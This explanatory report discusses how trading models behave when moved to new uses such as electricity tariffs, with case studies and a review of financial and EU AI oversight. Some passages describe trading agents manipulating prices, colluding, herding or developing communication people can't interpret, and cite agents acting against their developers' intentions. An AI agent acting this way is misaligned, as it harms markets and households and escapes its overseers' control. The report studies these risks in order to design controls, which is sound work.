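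The results apply more directly to a language model fine-tuned on finance and sold as a "trading AI", or to an agent that contains one. If the power company bought such a product, bad financial examples in the fine-tuning data could affect the model's answers to customers or its tariff planning. But its general abilities would have come from the text it was trained on before fine-tuning.

None of these studies tested the pure trading model. To do so, researchers could train two networks of the same design from scratch, one on lawful orders and the other on manipulative ones, then connect both to a simulated town's electricity tariffs and compare what they do.

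## Deployed systems that met new conditions or were given a new purpose

Outside experiments, organisations have used working models in conditions they didn't choose or given them new jobs, and some of the results are public. The cases below include a medical alarm that moved between hospitals, financial models exposed to unfamiliar market conditions, records and scores put to new uses, and a Chinese hedge fund that gave rise to a major developer of general AI. None involves a trading model that controls something outside finance.

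### A sepsis alarm in other people's hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had derived the model's weights from patients at some hospitals, and the weights stayed fixed when other hospitals used the model to rank their own patients.

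Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. In the same study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC range equivalent to 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs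 worse than claimed, research finds*.

About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, or 70 in every 1,000. At these rates, the alarm would flag about 190 of every 1,000 stays. Only 23 of those would involve sepsis, and the alarm would miss the other 47 cases.

The Michigan figure of 0.63 differed from Epic's partly because the two teams measured different things. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

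Including antibiotics among the model's inputs may also have caused problems. A doctor often orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so a model that uses her order as a clue can look accurate on past records without giving her new information.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model averaged 0.65. Epic replied that most of these studies looked at its first-generation models.

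### Training the alarm again in each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model first.

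| Health system | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These figures are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The second version also improved on the first, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version developed sepsis.

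It still behaved differently from place to place. With the settings in the table, a score of 20 would set off the alarm in Michigan but in none of the other three systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get an alarm that behaved very differently. The model also did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, since those cases are easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a long, complicated stay. False alarms remained common everywhere, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 warnings for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

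Wong and colleagues point out that the alarm was in use during the study, so it could have prompted doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis required both, so the alarm could have made its own forecasts look more accurate, an effect that resembles performative prediction. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alarm saved lives.

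Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the complication by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 later visits. The AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis they had used in training. For the same patients and scores, it was 0.94 and 0.85 with two other official definitions.

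The overall figure also depends on which patients the test includes. About two-thirds of these visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission to the same hospital. Most of those patients were at very low risk and are fairly easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

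Dutta and colleagues describe something close to retraining a method, in which Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs and the hospitals supplied the data. The second version's success is therefore weak evidence that knowledge gained in one hospital works in another. No study has compared the second version with and without local training at these sites, so the contribution of the local data is unknown.

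Another sepsis model, Duke Health's Sepsis Watch, seems to have worked well in a different health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. Wong and colleagues cite this test and describe the reported performance of Sepsis Watch and two similar models as generally better than that of the second version of Epic's model.

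All these moves were small compared with a move from shares to household electricity. The disease, the purpose and the kind of record stayed the same, but the first version still failed in some hospitals. More than 100 organisations still relied on it in August 2025, after that failure had been published. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### Financial models in unfamiliar markets

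A trading model can meet new conditions without leaving its own market. A fund run by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund firm that trades with computer models, lost 15.7% in the week ending 17 July 2026, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder's fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026). The fund aims to beat the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. The index fell by more than 12% that week, so the fund trailed it by less than 4 percentage points.

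HanTak, a rival whose similar fund lost an estimated 16.1%, explained the loss to its investors. Its models combine several signals, including some that follow recent price moves and others that bet against them. Losses on one had usually come with gains on another, but in July they all lost money. A fund that splits its money equally between two signals breaks even when one loses 4% and the other gains 4%, but loses 4% when both do. A model trained on years when the signals offset each other would underestimate the risk of them all losing at once.

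One bad week is poor evidence that a model has stopped working. Before July, High-Flyer's fund had beaten its index by an average of 24 percentage points a year for almost eight years. High-Flyer hasn't confirmed that HanTak's explanation applies to its own fund.

The same kind of surprise can make a fund collapse if it has borrowed heavily. Hall, who began trading in the 1990s, recalls that funds and banks were hiring mathematicians at the time to copy strategies like those of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). The general idea, he says, was to double up on a trade that went wrong. As more money follows one strategy, its profits shrink, and funds have to borrow more to keep their returns high. A fund that holds $25 of assets for every $1 of its own money loses all of its own money if those assets fall by 4%.

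After four years of success, LTCM nearly collapsed in 1998, and the US Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. Hall's account is a personal recollection and doesn't separate the model's errors from the effects of borrowing. A fund with the same forecasts and less debt might have survived.

The property website Zillow bought homes, renovated them and resold them, using computer estimates of their future prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, after paying more for many homes than it later expected to resell them for. In its results that autumn, the company reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million and blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

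The pandemic had made the housing market unusually volatile, but buying homes at the prices a model estimates can lose money even in a stable market, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values one at $320,000 and the other at $280,000, so its average error is zero. If a company offers what the model estimates and the owners know what their homes are worth, only the first owner sells, and the company overpays by $20,000. A company can therefore lose money on every purchase even if its model is right on average. It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss arose in this way.

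### Function creep

Function creep is the spread of a system or dataset from its original purpose to new ones, often so gradually that nobody decides whether the new use is justified. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) defines it as the unintended use of data for another purpose. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* quotes the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, who stresses that the change is hard to notice and open to dispute.

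A power company that buys a trading model to set tariffs has openly decided to repurpose it, so this is not function creep. It would be function creep if the company's staff later began using the model's forecasts to judge which households were likely to miss a payment, and nobody reviewed the change.

Kornweitz argues that such changes are normal, because developers build algorithmic systems to be reused. One of his examples is a workplace entry system that an employer later uses to track attendance. This is a fair objection to treating every new use as an accident, but finding out whether a new use works still takes a separate test each time.

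Criminal records are a well-documented case of data being put to a new use. American courts create these records to process cases, and companies turn them into background checks and risk scores for employers and landlords. Lageson interviewed people in New Jersey and analysed the public and private records of 104 residents. Some of the data were wrong or misleading, and some were impossible for the person concerned to discover.

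Accurate data can mislead. For example, an employer might read a correct record of a theft charge as proof of guilt, even though a court dropped the charge. Automated matching made the source of the data harder to trace, and many people in the study gave up trying to correct their records. A study of 104 people in one state can't give a national error rate, but it is good evidence of how the harm occurs.

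Using the cost of care as a substitute for the need for care was enough to cause harm in American healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), whose study Kornweitz describes, examined an algorithm that gave patients health risk scores based on the cost of their care. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier.

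Suppose that two equally ill people would cost $10,000 and $7,000 next year, because the second has more trouble getting appointments. A perfect cost forecast gives the second person a lower score, and a programme that offers extra help to everyone above $8,000 leaves that person out. Neither more accurate cost forecasts nor removing race from the inputs would help, as the algorithm had never used race.

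Credit records have also worked for a new purpose. Lenders collected them to judge whether people would repay loans, but American car insurers use them to build scores for predicting claims. The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2007 that these scores do predict claims, though it couldn't establish why. The insurers had fitted their scores to records of past claims, so they could test the new use directly. Some employers also check applicants' credit reports, but the link with insurance claims doesn't show that credit history predicts job performance, and there is much less evidence for that.

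### From earthquakes to burglaries

A mathematical method can travel much further than a set of weights. Seismologists predict aftershocks with Hawkes processes, which also generated some of the artificial order flow described earlier. Burglaries cluster too, because burglars often return to the same street. Mohler and colleagues therefore adapted the method to crime in 2011:

expected rate now = background rate + the sum of the remaining effects of past events

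Suppose a street normally has 0.1 burglaries a week, and each burglary adds 0.2 to this rate, an increase that halves every week. The expected rate is 0.3 a week right after a burglary, 0.2 after one week and 0.15 after two.

Hawkes processes are useful for modelling earthquakes, burglaries and share orders because events in all three tend to come in bursts. But each use needs its own data to estimate the background rate and the size and duration of each event's effect on later ones. Nothing learned about earthquakes helps to predict burglaries, apart from the idea that one event can lead to another.

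Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that, in trials with police in Los Angeles and Kent, England, the method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Some of the researchers had founded a company that sold the method, so independent trials would be stronger evidence. Los Angeles police stopped using the commercial version in 2020, citing the cost.

Crime forecasts can also be performative. If police patrol the streets that a program selects, they may record more offences there, and the program will select the same streets again. The effect should be weaker for burglary, which victims usually report themselves, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them.

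### What moved from High-Flyer to DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 and R1 language models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of AI research at the trading firm High-Flyer. The public record shows that DeepSeek received money, staff, computers and software from High-Flyer, but not that a trading model was turned into a general one.

The trading firm High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's work from its research budget, according to an earlier statement by Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). DeepSeek first took outside investment in 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). By November, investment in the company implied a value of $86 billion, The Straits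 Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports.

In May 2023, as DeepSeek was starting up, Liang described the other transfers in an interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). High-Flyer would lend the new company some of its staff. It had also built two large computers, one with 1,100 graphics chips for about 200 million yuan and a successor with about 10,000 chips for 1 billion yuan. Liang said a firm interested only in trading would have needed just a few chips.

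*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger computer that supports this. Its designers built it in 2021 to train many kinds of deep learning model, including ones for images and text. Most popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters, so the designers chose a cheaper way of connecting the chips. Each chip performed about 83% as well as one in Nvidia's standard system, and each group of eight cost about 60% as much. When large language models became important, the engineers added faster links between the chips.

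*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early family of DeepSeek models that wrote computer code. The team trained them from scratch, so they inherited no weights from a trading model, though High-Flyer did contribute the training software, HAI-LLM. The training data was 2 trillion tokens: 87% program code, 10% English text about code and 3% Chinese text.

The evidence for DeepSeek's later models is less direct. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study of how well R1 answers medical exam questions, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in several languages and built R1 on the same base model. A collection that large may well include writing about finance. But text about markets is very different from order flow, and training on it doesn't mean that a language model contains a trading model.

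Liang expressed an interest close to the hypothesis when he told Yu that High-Flyer's researchers wanted to know whether one approach could describe the whole financial market, and whether such approaches applied more widely. He didn't report an answer. In the same interview, he said that DeepSeek's language models weren't directly related to finance.

DeepSeek is therefore no evidence that a trading model can become general. It is also no evidence that this is impossible, because there is no public sign that High-Flyer tried to make one of its trading models general. Someone watching only those models for signs of general ability would have missed the creation of DeepSeek. High-Flyer also continued to trade, and its funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025.

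### Why these cases give no failure rate

| Case | What moved | What changed | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Fixed weights | Hospitals | AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan, against 0.76 to 0.83 promised | Measure and patients |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | Design, with local training | Hospitals | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems | Many false alarms |
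| Sepsis Watch | Existing model | Hospitals | Apparently good | Little direct comparison |
| High-Flyer fund, 2026 | Nothing | Market conditions | Lost 15.7% in a week | Signals failed together |
| LTCM, 1998 | Nothing | Market conditions | Near-collapse and rescue | Missing history and heavy borrowing |
| Zillow, 2021 | Nothing | Housing market | Business closed | Forecast errors became purchases |
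| Court records | Data | Court cases to background checks | Errors that people struggled to correct | Poor or misleading data |
| Health risk scores | Cost forecasts | Cost to medical need | Underrated Black patients' needs | Wrong measure |
| Credit records | Data | Lending to insurance and hiring | Predicted insurance claims; weak evidence for hiring | Each use needs its own test |
| Aftershock method | Mathematical method | Earthquakes to crime | Beat police analysts in trials | Police activity affects the data |
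| DeepSeek | Money, staff, computers and software | Trading to general AI | Successful language models | No trading model known to have moved |

Most of the cases in this table are failures, partly because failures attract researchers, journalists and lawsuits. Suppose organisations reuse 1,000 models and 50 fail badly, a failure rate of 5%. If half of the failures but only 1% of the successes become public, outsiders hear of 25 failures and about 10 successes, and might conclude that reuse fails about 70% of the time.

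Secrecy can also hide failures. A trading firm that loses money on a model in a new market has little reason to publish the details, and a company that tests a model privately and rejects it may never mention it. The review of 22 studies of Epic's tools comes closer to a fair sample because its researchers searched for all published outside tests, whatever their results. But hospitals chose whether to run and publish those tests, and a failure rate for medical models would be weak evidence about trading models.

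These failures had two causes. Some systems relied on health costs, billing codes or court records, which were poor measures of what people wanted to know. Others, in hospitals and financial markets, were used on patients or in conditions that differed from those in the past data. A simple formula could have caused most of the same harm, because neither problem requires a capable system.

No one has traced any of these failures to a system that pursued an aim of its own. This is weak reassurance, because most of the systems only produced scores or forecasts, which people or fixed rules then acted on. A sepsis score can't show goal misgeneralisation, since it doesn't choose actions. The record of older systems gives the power company good reason to check its measures and data, but the company can't use it to predict how a learning agent would behave once it controlled the tariffs.

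## How oversight changes when a model leaves finance

A trading model is subject to checks by the trading firm, the exchanges and their regulators. If the firm sells the model to a power company, most of these checks no longer apply. New ones may apply, depending largely on what the company intends to use the model for.

### Limits, kill switches and surveillance

Before one of the model's orders reaches an exchange, another program checks it against fixed limits. The European Union's 2017 technical standard for algorithmic trading requires firms to cap the size and value of each order, block prices too far from the market and limit how many messages they send. If the model orders 750,000 shares instead of 750, the program rejects the order, even if nobody knows why the model made the mistake.

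Firms also limit how large a position the model can build and how much it can lose before trading stops. The EU standard also requires a kill switch that immediately cancels unfilled orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so if the model has already bought a million shares, someone has to decide how and when to sell them.

A cap on order size wouldn't stop the hypothetical agent that bought 1,000 shares to get other funds to buy. Surveillance might, because it checks patterns of orders and price changes for manipulation. The EU standard requires firms to run automated surveillance of their own trading. Exchanges and regulators can also compare orders from different firms.

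Hall insists that the manager who puts a model to work remains responsible for it. If a complex model behaves differently from a simplified explanation of it, the manager can't use that as an excuse, because the manager chose it over a simpler model. Hall adds that the same simplified explanation can fit several subtly different models.

### Validation for a stated use

American banks also validate their models, which means checking that each one works for the bank's intended use. For 15 years the main reference was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

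The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the idea that a model's risk depends on its use. A bank should start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, normally validate the model before first using it, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The people who challenge the model should have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed.

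The regulators warn that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if a bank misapplies it. Before using a model beyond its original purpose, a bank should consider analysing the new use further and review its existing controls. Suppose a bank has validated an order-flow model for forecasting prices over the next second and now wants to use it to decide how much cash to hold for a crisis. The earlier validation provides very little evidence that the model will work for this, because the new use depends on what happens over weeks.

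This advice fits repurposing well, but the guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover hedge funds that aren't part of a bank.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, but it doesn't define either term. It clearly covers a regression that forecasts prices, but it may not cover a reinforcement-learning agent that places its own orders or a model such as TradeFM, which generates orders. The guidance therefore probably leaves out many of the systems that choose actions, whose goals are the hardest to check. The regulators leave banks to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems. In April 2026 the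 OCC said that the three agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use them.

### Quick feedback from profit and loss

Trading firms also find out quickly when something is wrong. Suppose the profit on each trade has a standard deviation of $50, and the market changes so that the model loses $2 a trade on average. The random error in the average of n trades is about 50/√n dollars, which is $1 after 2,500 trades, so the loss begins to stand out. A firm making 5,000 trades a day would have this warning after half a day, without having to understand the cause.

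The power company would have to wait much longer. Suppose its new evening tariff lowers peak demand by 3%, while weather and other chance factors change the peak by about 10% from day to day. The company uses the new tariff on a random half of evenings and the old one on the rest. With 89 evenings of each, the random error in the comparison is 10% × √(2/89), or 1.5%. The 3% effect would therefore take 178 days, longer than the winter, to stand out as clearly as the trading loss did.

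Giving different households different tariffs on the same evening would be faster, because the households would all have the same weather. But some effects would still take months to appear, such as unpaid bills, illness in cold homes or home battery purchases.

People may also disagree about whether a tariff has worked. A trading firm and its investors agree that losing money is bad, but at the power company, engineers want lower peak demand, managers may want more revenue, and households want affordable heating. The sepsis alarm's measured accuracy similarly depended on which official definition of sepsis the researchers used.

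Profit is an incomplete check even in finance. The agent that moved the price made money while other funds lost it, and regulators need market surveillance because some harmful trades are profitable. If the power company kept profit as its measure without any similar surveillance, it would lose the check that catches harmful but profitable actions.

### Hall's proposals for learning agents

In 2024 Hall suggested that developers should test trading agents built on deep neural networks in a sandbox, a closed simulation, with many other agents. This could reveal collusion or herding. He also warned that agents may develop ways of communicating that people can't interpret, which would make them hard to supervise even in a simulation.

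Second, Hall proposes that developers train the agent on the regulators' rule book. He takes the idea from Anthropic's 2022 work, in which a language model assessed its own answers against a written "constitution". He suggests that regulators or exchanges could require developers to train on their rule books, but he isn't sure this is necessary, since managers must already ensure that their algorithms comply. Each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model, correct any gap between the regulator's intention and the model's behaviour, and repeat the training so that the model retains the rules.

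Third, stress tests should look for hidden incentives as well as losses. Testers would search for the conditions under which the agent behaves worst and check whether it would amplify shocks for profit, as Hall fears Flo might. Hall wants firms to repeat the tests because the agent may forget what it learned or change in response to other agents.

The sandbox and the stress tests would be useful to the power company, but the market rule book would be much less useful. A ban on placing orders that a trader intends to cancel has no equivalent in household tariffs, and no market rule covers a family that can't afford heating. The company would need to train the model on consumer protection rules, and this training could overwrite some of what the model had learned about market rules.

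Hall doesn't report testing any of these proposals on a trading agent. The best support he cites is Anthropic's claim that its method made a language model's answers less harmful for a given level of helpfulness.

### What the Bank of England said in 2026

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He wanted to monitor risks including herding and closer links between important parts of the financial system. The committee later described the Bank's approach to AI in finance as "wait and see". Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

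In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same trigger in similar ways, they could make a market shock worse, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. Regulators therefore need to know whether the financial system can detect and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

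Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Spending ten seconds on each of 5,000 orders would take almost 14 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the IMF's 2024 finding that most of the market participants it heard from considered a human in the loop essential. A person may still be able to set an agent's limits, watch for unusual behaviour and stop the agent if necessary.

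Breeden raised the possibility of emergency stops that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A firm's kill switch stops only that firm's orders, which may not be enough if hundreds of firms use similar agents. The Bank of England was also working with Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate what makes agents herd. Breeden suggested that the researchers could explore whether to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives.

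CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as signalling a need for special AI regulation, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden's own wording was more cautious. She said more sophisticated governance "may be needed" and presented the market-wide stops as a question for research.

*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by 12 November Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This doesn't contradict his October 2025 statement, which was about the risk at that time. He had raised similar concerns in his 2024 speech.

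The Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK's financial stability, discussed AI agents on 19 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent incidents as evidence that agents become more likely to act against their developers' and users' intentions as they take on more complex tasks with less human involvement. The Committee called for strong access controls, monitoring, and rigorous testing of the models and the controls, including by outside specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also considered what could happen when agents at different firms respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

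These judgements mostly concern AI agents in general, and the Committee doesn't discuss trading models that move to other industries. Its advice on access controls would still help the power company. For example, engineers could let the model propose a tariff but give it no access to the billing system, and have a separate program apply only tariffs within a fixed range.

### The checks before and after the move

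The power company would have to rebuild several of the trading firm's checks in a different form.

| Check | At the trading firm | After the move to household tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Caps on orders, positions and losses | The old caps lapse, and the company needs limits on prices and price changes |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders | The company needs a safe tariff to fall back on |
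| Surveillance | The firm, exchanges and regulators look for manipulation | Market surveillance lapses, and energy and consumer regulators take over |
| Validation | Covers the stated trading use | The old results don't cover tariffs, so the company must start again |
| Profit and loss | Can give a warning within hours | Slower, and a poor measure of harm to households |
| Human approval | Impractical for thousands of orders | Practical for a daily tariff |
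| Responsibility | The trading manager and the firm | The power company and whoever approves the tariff |

The kill switch would need the most redesign. A trading firm can stop trading for an afternoon, but when a program that sets electricity prices shuts down, households keep using electricity and the company still has to charge them something. It could return to last month's fixed tariff, but if the program had been keeping evening prices high, the sudden drop could lead thousands of households to turn on their heating at once. The company would need to test this fallback as well as the program.

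Human approval becomes easier, because a tariff with hourly prices contains only 24 numbers and the company can publish it a day ahead, so an employee has time to read it and compare it with yesterday's. She still needs to know what a dangerous tariff looks like, and she can't learn that from the vendor's experience in share trading.

Some market checks would apply again if the company also used the model to buy electricity from generators. EU rules on wholesale energy markets prohibit manipulation and require controls on algorithmic trading. The same model could then be subject to one set of rules when buying power and another when setting household prices.

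### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on high-risk uses of AI. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider has specified, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions, sales materials and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

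Share trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the trading firm in the example is the provider of a system that isn't high-risk. The power company becomes a deployer when it buys the model.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk and the new purpose makes it high-risk. This can happen even if the model's weights stay the same. A company can also become a provider by putting its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or by substantially modifying one.

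The power company would then take over the provider's duties, which include managing risks throughout the system's life, checking the quality of the training data, keeping technical documents and logs, and designing the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The trading firm would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would normally have to supply the information the power company needed. The trading firm can avoid that duty by stating clearly in advance that customers must not turn its model into a high-risk system. A power company that ignored such a statement could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the trading firm's documents.

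Article 25 matters less if the company retrains the method from scratch, because the company has then developed the new system itself and is its provider from the beginning.

Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

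### Would an electricity pricing model be high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI systems in electricity supply only if they serve as safety components in managing or operating it. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Its introductory text describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety, such as water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres.

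An ordinary tariff program probably doesn't qualify as high-risk. It shifts demand and collects revenue, and if it fails, the usual result is a bad bill or a higher peak in demand. Other equipment protects the cables from overload. On this reading, using a purchased trading model to set tariffs would not make the company a provider under Article 25, and the Act's high-risk duties would not apply.

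The answer could change if the network came to depend on the program. For example, the company might stop reinforcing a local cable because the program can raise prices within minutes when the cable is close to overheating. The program would then be protecting equipment, and its failure could cause a fire or cut off a neighbourhood. That would make it much more like a safety component, even if its code hadn't changed since it was setting ordinary tariffs.

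A court or regulator would have to stretch the definition to include the ordinary program on the ground that it endangers health. A family might turn off its heating after a price rise on a freezing night, but the harm would come from a price rather than a technical failure, which is far from the Act's examples.

A smaller change of use could have a greater legal effect. If staff used the model's forecasts to judge which customers were likely to miss payments, as in the earlier example of function creep, the company would probably be assessing creditworthiness. The Act lists this as high-risk, and its introductory text gives access to electricity as one reason. Article 25 could then make the company a provider because of a side use that nobody had formally approved, while the program that set prices for every household remained outside the high-risk rules.

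### A stricter rule for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose, but it treats a change of purpose more strictly. Under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market generally takes on the manufacturer's duties, even if the new purpose is no riskier than the old one.

A company that wanted to sell an approved sepsis-detection program for predicting heart failure would need new clinical evidence for heart failure. Article 25 of the AI Act imposes no equivalent requirement when a system moves between two uses outside the high-risk list, such as from share trading to setting ordinary tariffs.

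A trading model used in a hospital to forecast how many beds will be occupied tomorrow probably wouldn't be a medical device, because that purpose is administrative. If the hospital's supplier sold it to predict which patients would develop sepsis, it would be a device, and the supplier would need clinical evidence. Under both laws, the seller gives the first description of the product's purpose. This is a weakness, because the seller may describe the purpose narrowly while customers use the product for something else.

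### Requirements and evidence

A legal requirement isn't evidence that complying with it prevents harm, and there can't yet be any direct evidence for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which start in December 2027 at the earliest. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including electricity supply, the provider will check its own compliance without an outside assessor.

Trading limits have a longer record, and they partly worked when a trader at Citigroup in London made a mistake in May 2022. The trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Citigroup in 2024, found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up warning had failed because the trader could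 dismiss it without reading the whole list of alerts.

The Citigroup case supports using limits that reject an order outright rather than warnings that a busy person can click through. But the original error was human, and an unusually large order is the easiest kind to catch. The case gives little indication of how the same controls would handle the much harder problem of a learning agent that placed thousands of small, harmful orders.

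The evidence for model validation is less direct. The American regulators based their revised guidance on supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, but they don't report how many failures validation has prevented. Prevented failures are hard to count because a bank that rejects a bad model never learns exactly what the model would have cost. According to the Bank of England record, the Financial Policy Committee aims to make sure that the financial system can contain disruption, keep essential services running and recover. The Committee doesn't expect its measures to eliminate disruption.

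The power company could test its controls before relying on them. Its engineers could plant 100 faulty tariffs in a simulation, some with absurd prices and others with a small increase every night. If the price cap rejected 70 and the employee who approved tariffs caught half of the remaining 30, 15 would reach customers. The engineers could look at those 15, add a limit on the total increase over a month, and run the test again with new faults.
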